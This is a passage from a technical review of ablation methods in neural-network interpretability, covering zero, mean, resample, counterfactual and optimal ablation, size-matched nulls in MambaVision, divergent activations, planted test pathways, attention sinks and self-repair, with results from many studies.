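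Training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero, makes zero a roughly neutral replacement value because later layers learn to treat it as missing information. For models trained this way, Li and Janson accept zero ablation as an accurate measure of the effect of deleting a component. But dropout also pushes a model to spread each computation over many components, so it changes the reliance that the ablation is supposed to measure.

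Their proposal for ordinary models is optimal ablation, which they support with a short proof. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the constant $a$ replaces the component's output. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its effect is an average of $g(a)$ over the possible replacements. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}}=\min_a g(a)\le \mathbb{E}_a[g(a)].$$

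Zero, mean and resample ablation use replacements that are independent of the input, so none of them can have a smaller effect than optimal ablation. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, because their replacements still carry information about the input.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss increase beyond the one caused by the best constant is due to spoofing, since that constant raises the loss less while conveying no more information about the input. They can't compute the best constant directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The effects they report may therefore be slightly above the true minimum.

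The comparison of methods used the indirect object identification task and covered every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small. Each effect is a KL divergence from the intact model.

| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
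| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The rank correlations are more worrying for the usual inference than the differences in effect size. If zero ablation made every effect nine times too large, the order of the components would stay the same. With a rank correlation of 0.59, a list of the most important components made by zero ablation can differ considerably from one made with matched prompts. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods, and they count the fact that it and optimal ablation agree most closely in optimal ablation's favour.

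Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree more on the ranking of components than on the size of their effects. For the median component, the optimal effect is 88.9 percent of the counterfactual effect, but the average optimal effect is only about an eighth of the average counterfactual effect. The gap must therefore lie mostly in components with large counterfactual effects, the ones researchers usually want to study.

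The same pattern holds for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for sets of connections between components that could do the task alone, ablating every other connection. When they kept 1,000 of about 32,000 connections, the remaining loss was 32 percent lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual values, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with resampled values. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. The best automatically found circuit of that size had a loss 29 percent lower than the handmade one under optimal ablation, but 84 to 85 percent lower under the other methods. Li and Janson think a good measure should rate the handmade circuit highly because the people who built it understood the mechanism. This is reasonable evidence for optimal ablation, though it assumes that those people were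 right about the mechanism.

A test on factual recall much like Zhang and Nanda's removed the subject from each prompt and checked which parts of GPT-2 XL could restore the answer. The right answer's probability averaged 30.6 percent in the intact model, 12.3 percent after noise was added to the subject's token embeddings, and 8.7 percent after they were replaced with an optimal constant. The constant did more damage because the noise left some information about the subject in place. The constant also showed more clearly which layers restored the answer. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, whereas with noise no window of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2 percent. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise.

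### Is the smallest effect the right one?

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component, which the smallest loss increase across all constant replacements answers. The same question arises naturally in pruning, where an engineer can easily install any constant. A small loss increase with the best constant is informative in a way that a large increase with zero isn't, because it means that some fixed value works about as well as the real output. On those inputs, the model can therefore do without the component's response to the input.

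Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant differs from neutrally removing the component. In the worked example, zero ablation raises the loss by 10 because it leaves the model's output 3 too low. Under Li and Janson's definition, nine tenths of that increase is spoofing, since a better constant exists. But the zero inserted nothing false; it removed a fixed contribution that the rest of the model needed. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the component stopped working should count that part of the increase.

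The optimal constant also depends on the test inputs. Suppose that the component's output has a mean of 3 on prose and −3 on computer code, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. On prose alone, the zero effect is 10 and the optimal effect is 1. On an equal mixture of prose and code, the overall mean is 0, and the zero, mean and optimal effects are all 10. On prose alone, replacing the output with 3 preserves the signal that the text is prose and removes only the small fluctuations around it. Optimal ablation can therefore make a component that recognizes the type of text look unimportant when the test uses only one type. Zero ablation avoids this problem, but zero may be a meaningless value to the model.

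"Smallest" also depends on what a researcher is allowed to optimize. For single components, Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each of the early token positions. For circuits, they fit one constant per component and use it at every position after the start of the text. They decided against a separate constant for each connection, which would lower the loss further, partly because so many adjustable numbers might add to what the model can compute. They also fit the constant for a head before the head's final matrix, so that it can only write to the residual stream what the head itself could have written. These limits are sensible, but they come from a judgment about what counts as removal rather than from the proof.

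Li and Janson note that the constant may also bring into use mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for a complex task because idle mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument fits poorly with indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has heads that contribute little until someone ablates the name movers.

Their other concern is that for some components, every constant replacement does harm. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often, a second component always outputs the same value as the first, and the next layer multiplies them. The product is always 1. If a constant $a$ replaces the first output, the average squared error is $1+a^2$, so the best choice is 0 and the effect is still 1. The model's output never carried information about the input, but any constant breaks the match between the two components. Resampling has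 a larger effect, 2, because it makes the product −1 half of the time.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which breaks weight matrices into small pieces, uses a stricter standard than optimal ablation. It counts a piece as unimportant on an input only if researchers can ablate it by any amount, partly or wholly, without changing the output, whereas optimal ablation needs only one harmless replacement. The component whose output the next layer squares is unimportant by the optimal measure but important by this one, because halving its output changes the result from 1 to 0.25. The stricter standard seems better for claiming that a model ignores a component, since a model that really ignored it would give the same output whatever the component's value, but it is unnecessarily strict for deciding whether to prune.

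### The reference set defines the task

Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference set. When every reference prompt calls for a name, replacing a head's output with its average over those prompts keeps the signal that a name comes next and removes only the evidence about which name. If the reference set is ordinary web text, the average carries much less of that signal. A description of a mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it states which inputs were averaged.

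Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured the consequences in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They started from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had tested with mean ablation, which kept 87 percent of the intact model's margin between the two names. Then they varied the experiment:

- Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score.
- Replacing outputs at every token position, instead of exempting the positions where the circuit uses a head, lowered it too.
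- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, raised the score. With token positions specified, the median was well over 100 percent.
- Computing the average from more prompts raised the score steadily, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names.

The score also depended on the order of the two names in the sentence and on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Dividing the average margins gave a lower score than averaging the ratios for individual prompts. Those ratios varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ greatly from it on many individual prompts.

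Miller and colleagues also give a case in which zero and resample ablation lead to different circuits and both are correct. They used Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the role of every part is known. One of these models computes, at each position, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. An attention head in its second layer takes only the position of each token directly from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling that connection changes nothing, and resample ablation leaves it out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes the connection because zeroing it destroys the position information.

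An earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms scored them against a reference circuit made up of the connections that the model needs under zero ablation. The algorithms themselves used resample ablation, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and had every algorithm work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. So there may be no single correct list of components for a set of prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one.

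The replacement value can decide which research method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests methods that rank a model's internal parts by importance, replacing all but the top-ranked parts with their values on another input. Several gradient-based methods do well in this test, but much less well when the replacement values are zeros. The replacement also changes the baseline of one score. When nothing is kept from the original input, the score is 0 with values from the other input and about 0.5 with zeros, presumably because the other input's values make the model give that input's answer, while zeros make neither answer more likely.

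Counterfactual ablation can test a more precise question than the other methods, but it needs prompts that match token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" added. The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so an activation from "a" replaces the one at "city", and this mismatch can raise the loss for reasons unrelated to negation. They saw a related problem with resampling, which had fairly low effects on a task where the model completes the end year of a war or a deal and all prompts share one sentence pattern, but high effects on indirect object identification, where the patterns differ. Ordinary text seldom comes in matching pairs, so studies of it usually have to use zeros, means, resampled values or optimized constants.

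### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

Much of the evidence against zero ablation comes from GPT-2, which may be an unusual case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1 percent of units most responsive to each grammatical phenomenon it tested, then compared how much accuracy fell when those units were set to zero and when they were set to a mean. The two drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but at 0.766 in a Gemma model and 0.541 in GPT-2.

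The correlations were high in five models because their average activations were around a ten-thousandth or less, so replacing an activation with its mean was almost the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2, the means often differed significantly from zero. Anyone can check whether the means are close to zero before choosing between the two methods, using only a set of recorded activations.

Results from larger ablations in recent models are mostly consistent with this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with means. When it ablated circuits of heads and MLP blocks in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Some of that agreement may come from the size of the ablations, since removing a large enough circuit will wreck the model under either method. For circuits of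 single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuits were found. With one of the two ways of finding circuits, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating other tasks' neurons did on average, by 29 percentage points with zeros and 36 with means. Both methods suggest that these neurons are fairly specific to a task, but the degree of specificity depends on the replacement value.

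*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both zeros and means as replacements for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by about 41 percent with zeros and 36 percent with means. Results varied by 6 or 7 points between random subsets of the test, so the roughly 5-point difference between the two replacements could easily be chance.

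The replacement value matters more when effects are small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their single-ablation effects to test whether the ranking would identify the backup heads for indirect object identification. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with random values of the same mean and spread, and 0.75 with means. A better replacement value helped, but not enough to make single ablations good at finding backup heads. A ranking method that also ablates other heads scored at least 0.94 with every replacement.

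Park and colleagues had to choose a replacement value for long mathematical reasoning, where prompts differ so much in length and content that no reference set is a close match. They wanted to know whether attention heads that became active during reasoning training matter more than heads that were active only in the original model. In a pilot on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they replaced the outputs of five heads of each kind with their means. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They judged that mean ablation didn't distinguish the groups well enough, so they used zeros for the main experiments.

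That is a risky reason to prefer zeros, because the groups may really have been about equally important, and a bigger contrast doesn't make a method more accurate. The ranking under zero ablation also differed between competitions. On the same competition, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0. On the 2025 AIME, another mathematics competition, zeroing the reasoning heads had the larger effect, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 for the original model's heads. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 16.6 and 23.3 is two problems.

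Park and colleagues treat a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal", not as a measure of what the heads compute. This caution matters most for a third group of heads in the same model, those from its circuit for trivia questions. Zeroing them reduced the score to 0 on all four benchmarks. The model evidently can't reason with zeros in those places, but it may have needed only the heads' usual output, not anything they computed about the problem. Replacing the same heads' outputs with their means would help separate the two possibilities.

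## How much of the damage comes from the disturbance itself?

Replacing a component's output $A(x)$ with a value $a$ adds the vector $\Delta = a - A(x)$ to the residual stream. Adding any vector of that length at the same location might have raised the loss about as much. The loss increase, usually attributed to the information the model no longer has, would then measure how sensitive later layers are to changes at that location. If two components computed equally useful things, the one writing to the more sensitive location would look more important.

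Choosing a better replacement value doesn't rule this out. Even the optimal constant moves the residual stream on almost every input. What the test needs is a comparison with other disturbances. For a small disturbance $\delta$, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(h+\delta)-L(h)\approx g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at that point in the network and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If $\delta$ has a fixed length and a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the first term averages to zero and the second to $\|\delta\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2d$. This average depends only on the length and the location. A size-matched null estimates it by experiment: it adds a disturbance of the same size at the same place, unrelated to what the component computed.

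### Size-matched nulls in image classifiers

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this comparison on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. MambaVision is a family of classifiers in which some blocks use attention and others use Mamba, a state-space module that scans the parts of an image in order. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ over 256 reference images, which adds $\Delta=\bar x-x$ to the residual stream. They then built two kinds of null from the same $\Delta$:

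- The shuffled null puts the entries of $\Delta$ in a different order. The order is random but the same for every image, and Kousar and Zia averaged the results over ten such orders.
- The sign-flip null leaves every entry in place and reverses the signs of a random half or so of them. Large entries therefore stay where large entries normally occur.

Both preserve the exact length of $\Delta$ on every image. The *content effect* of block $b$ is the difference in accuracy between the null and the real ablation, in percentage points:

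$$C_b=\mathrm{acc}_b^{\text{null}}-\mathrm{acc}_b^{\text{real}}.$$

The two terms are the percentages of images the model classifies correctly under each intervention. A positive $C_b$ means the real ablation does more damage than a shuffled disturbance of the same size.

In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three models, the real and shuffled damage are nearly equal. Ablating a single block lowers accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points from a baseline of 82.19 percent, and the two kinds of damage have a rank correlation of 0.83 across the 12 blocks. The average content effect is −0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. This interval falls within the limit for equivalence of ±0.10 points, which Kousar and Zia had set after a pilot but before the main runs.

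They ran the same test on two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that it could detect content at all. These are some of the individual results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Model and block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, first attention block | 1.13 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, second Mamba block | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
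| MambaVision-T, last attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 0 | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

In MambaVision-T, the shuffled disturbance does at least as much damage as ablation at the first attention block, which a standard analysis would call the model's most important block. Sensitivity also varies greatly between locations. Two blocks whose ablations disturb the stream by the same relative amount, about 0.19 of its length, cause 0.58 and 0.08 points of damage. At the attention blocks, the damage from the shuffled disturbance grows almost exactly in proportion to the disturbance's size. MambaVision always places Mamba blocks before attention blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't show whether the attention blocks' extra sensitivity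 comes from attention or from depth.

A block that costs only 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, which makes near-equivalence easy to achieve in MambaVision. Kousar and Zia therefore also scaled the content effects by the damage:

$$R^2=\frac{S_{\text{content}}}{S_{\text{damage}}},\qquad S_{\text{damage}}=\sum_b d_b^2,\qquad S_{\text{content}}=\sum_b\,[\,C_b^2-v_b\,]_+.$$

Here $d_b$ is the accuracy lost from ablating block $b$, $v_b$ is the sampling variance of $C_b$, and the plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

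| Model | Average damage per block (points) | $R$ for accuracy | $R$ for rank of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On this scale, MambaVision is no longer unusual in accuracy. Its content share is about the same as Swin-T's, and MambaVision-B's is too small to distinguish from noise.

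The figure of 0.91 for DeiT-Small also needs careful interpretation, because $R$ squares the content effects. An effect of a given size raises $R$ equally whether the ablation or its null did more damage. Layer 0, where the null did over seven times as much damage as the ablation, supplies about three quarters of the numerator. Without that layer, $R$ would be about 0.46.

### Loss and rank give different answers

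The near-equivalence in MambaVision-T holds for accuracy and for the rank of the correct class, but not for loss. The log-probability of the correct class differs significantly between the real ablation and the null in almost every block, by up to about 0.1 nats. Ablating any of the first four Mamba blocks raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.05 nats more than the nulls do. In the last two attention blocks, the nulls raise it by 0.04 to 0.10 nats more than the ablation does. One of these two blocks also has the largest positive content effect in accuracy.

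Kousar and Zia attribute the disagreement to the model's confidence. MambaVision-T is underconfident, since its top guess has an average probability of 0.61 but is right 82 percent of the time. An intervention can therefore sharpen its predictions and raise the correct class's average probability while lowering accuracy. Sharpening alone does not change the correct class's rank, and the nulls closely reproduce the real damage when it is measured by rank. For the first attention block, the average of $\ln(1+\text{rank})$, counting the top class as rank 0, rises by 0.0238 under the real ablation and by 0.0235 and 0.0229 under the two nulls.

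This is a good explanation of why the metrics disagree, but the differences in loss still matter. Most ablation studies of language models report loss or KL divergence, and a change in confidence counts as an effect under both. A researcher who ran Kousar and Zia's test with loss as the metric would have found content effects in most of the blocks.

### Groups of blocks

The group ablations give the clearest evidence that a block's content can matter even when ablating that block alone has no measurable effect. Ablating all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T at once lowers accuracy by 3.90 points, which is 3.7 times the sum of the drops from ablating each block alone. Ablating all six attention blocks lowers it by 20.58 points, or 7.0 times the corresponding sum. Across the three model sizes, the ratio ranges from 3.7 to 8.4.

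Any set of disturbances might add up in this way if they pointed in similar directions. Giving each block its own shuffled order would destroy that alignment and make the null too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore also used the same order for all the blocks in a stage, so that aligned disturbances stayed aligned. This null does 1.80 points of damage for the Mamba group and 7.81 for the attention group. Across the three models, its damage is 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum for single nulls, far below the ratios for real ablation. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, however, aligned nulls reproduce most of the extra damage. Among the four strongest pairs, real ablation does significantly more damage in only one, by 0.84 points.

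Freezing part of a block's computation shows the same pattern. Mamba blocks adjust their scan to the input. Replacing the adjustable parameters with fixed averages in any one block reduces performance by at most 0.23 points. Doing this in all six blocks, while still letting the parameters vary with position in the image, reduces it by 0.79 points, about a fifth of what the whole Mamba group contributes.

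The result also depends on the test images. Ablating the first Mamba block does 4.1 points more damage than its null when Gaussian noise is added to the images, but only 0.08 points more on clean images. At a higher image resolution, the mean content effect is +0.23 points with averages computed at that resolution, but about zero with averages from the original resolution. Averages from the original resolution add an unnatural component to both the ablation and its null, which can hide the difference between them.

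### Is the null a fair comparison?

A null of equal size may itself be unnatural, because shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small and produce a vector that later layers weren't trained to handle. Layer 0 of DeiT-Small is the clearest example. Its content effect of −8.75 points means that the null greatly overestimated the damage from the disturbance, not that the layer's information was harmful.

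Kousar and Zia give two reasons to think this didn't produce the main result. In MambaVision-T, the sign-flip null keeps the size of every entry in place and still gives an average content effect of −0.005 points. Resample ablation also ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. The sign-flip result is good evidence, but the agreement between the two ablations is much weaker evidence because both remove what the block computed about the image. Their rankings should agree whether the damage comes from lost content or from fragile locations.

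Changes of equal size can also have very different effects. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, altered the residual stream of Pythia-410M at every position in eight middle layers, where the vectors typically had a length of 15 to 25. Rotating each vector so that it moved a distance of 1 raised the loss by 0.368 nats, while lengthening or shortening it by 1 raised the loss by 0.009 nats. One likely reason is that normalization removes the vector's overall scale before each component uses it.

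The order reversed on a test of subject–verb agreement, where, at a distance of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 points and rotation lowered it by 1.6. The pattern also differed in models with another kind of normalization. Giving two disturbances the same size is therefore a weak way to match them, and how well it works depends on the model and the metric.

A random null can be too mild as well as too harsh. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the predictions far more than random errors of the same length did, which suggested that the reconstructions were pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference between two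 of them as the direction of the error. These errors changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did, though the match varied by layer. Real activations vary mostly along certain directions, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to those than to a typical random direction. For the same reason, a component could show a positive content effect even if its particular information didn't matter.

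Another way to make a null more natural is to build it from things the model represents. To test a chosen set of autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes other features in random order until their sum is about as long as that of the chosen set. This avoids meaningless directions, but the control also removes real content. The comparison can therefore show that the chosen features matter more than the others, but if it finds no difference, both sets may still matter.

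Natural replacement values can also cause damage of their own. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero, mean and counterfactual ablation of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation, which uses natural values, lowers accuracy the most because of spoofing, meaning that the replacement values carry false information about the input.

Kousar and Zia's null has another limit, whichever direction is chosen. A real ablation removes the component's output, while the null leaves the output in place and adds noise to it. Suppose the missing information does 1 point of damage, moving the stream towards its average does none in itself, and noise of the same size does 1 point. The content effect is then 0, even though all the damage from the ablation came from missing information.

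When the content effect is near zero, noise does about as much damage as the ablation, so the ablation score alone isn't evidence that the component's content mattered. The model may still use that content. A positive content effect shows that the damage depended on the direction of the removed signal, as expected if the content mattered. Covariance-matched nulls are the natural next check, because they test whether the model is just sensitive to changes in that direction.

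### Do the results carry over to language models?

MambaVision is only one family of image classifiers, ablating one of its blocks does unusually little damage, and only one trained version of each size is available. Language models often have a few extremely large activations, which make shuffled disturbances especially unnatural. Existing controls in language models also tend to match something other than the size of the disturbance. Huang, for example, compared his five selected heads with 1,000 random draws of heads. The selected heads mattered more than typical ones, but ablating them may also have disturbed the residual stream more.

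*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) ablates a few directions that track how many characters a language model has written on the current line. As a control, it ablates the same number of random directions. This matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the disturbance, because a few random directions in a large space usually contain very little of the activation. However, ablating the character-count directions has a large effect only when the next token is a line break. General fragility is unlikely to explain damage concentrated on exactly the predictions for which the character count is useful.

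*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) studies language models with layers that update some of their own weights while reading. Removing one term from these updates, the layer's current prediction, raised perplexity from 12.77 to 13.15 in a model with 760 million parameters. As a control, the paper also rescaled the rest of the update to its original length. Perplexity was still 13.13, so the change in length explains almost none of the damage. But the removal had changed the length by less than 2 percent on average, so there was little to correct. The control also matched the length of the update rather than the size of the disturbance.

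### Activations that no input produces

Ordinary interventions also produce unnatural vectors, though less extreme ones than those in a shuffled null. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce. They use a geometric argument to show how an intervention can create a divergent activation even when every replacement value comes from a natural input.

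Suppose that two numbers in the network always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around their joint average. One input gives $(r,0)$ and another gives $(0,r)$, measured from the centre. Taking the first number from one input and the second number from the other gives $(r,r)$, at a distance of

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2$$

from the centre. No natural input produces that combination. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, where each number varies freely whatever the other one is. Resample ablation mixes inputs in the same way on a larger scale.

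They also found that three other common methods produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. These methods were adding the average difference between two classes of activations, inserting autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned directions between inputs.

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If a vector $h$ is used only by a weight matrix $W$, and $Wv=0$, then adding $v$ to $h$ doesn't change the output, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. An ablation that moves the residual stream only in such directions doesn't change the loss, even if the resulting activations are unnatural.

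*Pernicious* divergence brings into use a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that chooses class A whenever any of three units is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The third unit is 0 on every natural input of both classes, and only the other two units signal class A. On the class B input $(0,0,1,0)$, all three units are 0. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. This raises the third unit to 0.5 while the others stay at 0, and the network's output becomes class A. The change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs, but a researcher would conclude that the added vector carries the model's signal for class A.

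Such a pathway can also be dormant, affecting the answer only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention leaves the answer at A in some contexts and changes it to a third class in others, so testing in one context would miss this difference.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An unusual route doesn't undermine the claim that a vector can control the model's answer, but it can undermine the claim that the model normally produces the answer this way. When a component is ablated, pathways that are active only because of the ablation may cause some of the loss increase, or may hide an increase that would otherwise appear.

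### Tests against planted pathways

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit becomes active only if the internal vector goes further in a certain direction than it does on any of the test prompts, so the models' answers to those prompts stay the same. Liu and Chen then intervened on internal vectors to change the answer, such as from "he" to "she". If switching off the planted pathways undid a successful change, that change had worked through the wrong mechanism.

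In Liu and Chen's tests, an altered vector's distance from natural ones did not reliably reveal whether an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so chance is 0.5. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. A plausible reason is that a small push can trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the model's normal route often takes a larger one. A typical-looking replacement value therefore does not guarantee that the effect is genuine.

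Testing later parts of the network worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Those cases are fairly easy, since limiting the neurons partly switches the pathway off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Restricting whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons raised the score to at least 0.73 on most tasks in those models, but the score was only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

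In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that the most visible kind of hidden pathway is rare, because the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted examples of it. The check caught at most 2.6 percent of the examples in which only the combination of neuron activity was unusual, so its results are almost no evidence of how common those are. Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular answer, which ablations are not, and their figures don't measure how much of an ablation's loss increase comes from unnatural activity.

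They trained a direction to change the pronoun in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, and 81 to 100 percent of its successes worked mainly through those pathways. This result is relevant to Li and Janson's concern that an optimal constant may bring idle mechanisms into use. The risk is probably smaller for a single constant, which has much less freedom than a direction trained to transfer information between prompts, but low loss under the best constant doesn't prove that the model is using its normal mechanism.

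### The first token

In language models, much of an ablation's damage can come from a single position. Many models direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and have a few extremely large activations there. Researchers call this position the attention sink. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows how it can distort the apparent damage from an ablation.

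Armstrong studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to the next. He found a direction $u$ in the residual stream that carries the influence, and removed it across a band of layers by setting

$$h\leftarrow h-\big((h\cdot u)-m\big)\,u,$$

where $m$ is the average of $h\cdot u$ over ordinary text, leaving out the first token. In 19 instruction-tuned models, this eliminated at least 86 percent of the influence. The side effects on ordinary text varied widely. Perplexity rose by at most 9 percent in 14 of the models, but by 81 percent in Qwen3-32B, and in Gemma-2-27B it reached 15.4 times its original value, a loss increase of 2.73 nats.

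Repeating the ablation with the first token left untouched removed just as much of the earlier answer's influence. Perplexity now rose by at most 1.3 percent (0.013 nats) in 18 of the 19 models, and by 10 percent (0.096 nats) in Gemma-2-27B. Nearly all the original loss increase had therefore come from disturbing the first token. That increase was evidence that the models relied on the first token's activations, but not that they relied on the information Armstrong set out to remove.

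The size of the disturbance doesn't explain why perplexity rose more in some models than in others. How far the ablation moved the first token along $u$ had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the rise in perplexity. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, was how closely $u$ aligned with the direction along which activations vary most in ordinary text. Leaving every position with unusually large activations untouched worked less well than leaving only the first token untouched, and Gemma-2-27B still had 2.61 times its original perplexity under the broader exemption. For ablations that use means, a separate mean for the first position is a simple precaution, similar to the separate constants that Li and Janson fit for early positions.

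An ablation can still do harm when it barely raises perplexity. Removing the direction from Qwen3-4B at every token except the first raised perplexity by only 1.3 percent but reversed about a third of the model's answers to yes-or-no questions asked on their own.

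## How do other components compensate for an ablated one?

Later parts of the network often restore some of the logit lost to an ablation. This is called self-repair, and the loss increase reflects only the damage that remains after it.

### Direct and total effects

A component's output affects the prediction both directly, through the unembedding, and indirectly, through the later components that read it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separated the two with definitions from causal inference. Let $a$ be the component's output, $\tilde a$ its replacement, $M(a)$ the outputs of all later components when this one outputs $a$, and $y$ the logit of interest. Then

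$$\text{direct effect}=y(\tilde a,M(a))-y(a,M(a)),$$

$$\text{total effect}=y(\tilde a,M(\tilde a))-y(a,M(a)).$$

The direct effect of an ablation is its effect when later components are held at their outputs from the intact run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes how those components respond.

The direct effect needs no extra run. With the final normalization's divisor fixed, each logit is a sum of terms from the components, so a researcher can read off how much a head adds to the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this amount the head's direct effect, DE, and define

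$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token, but ablating it lowers the token's logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$ logits. If the logit fell by more than 0.5, the self-repair would be negative, which Rushing and Nanda would describe as breakage of later components.

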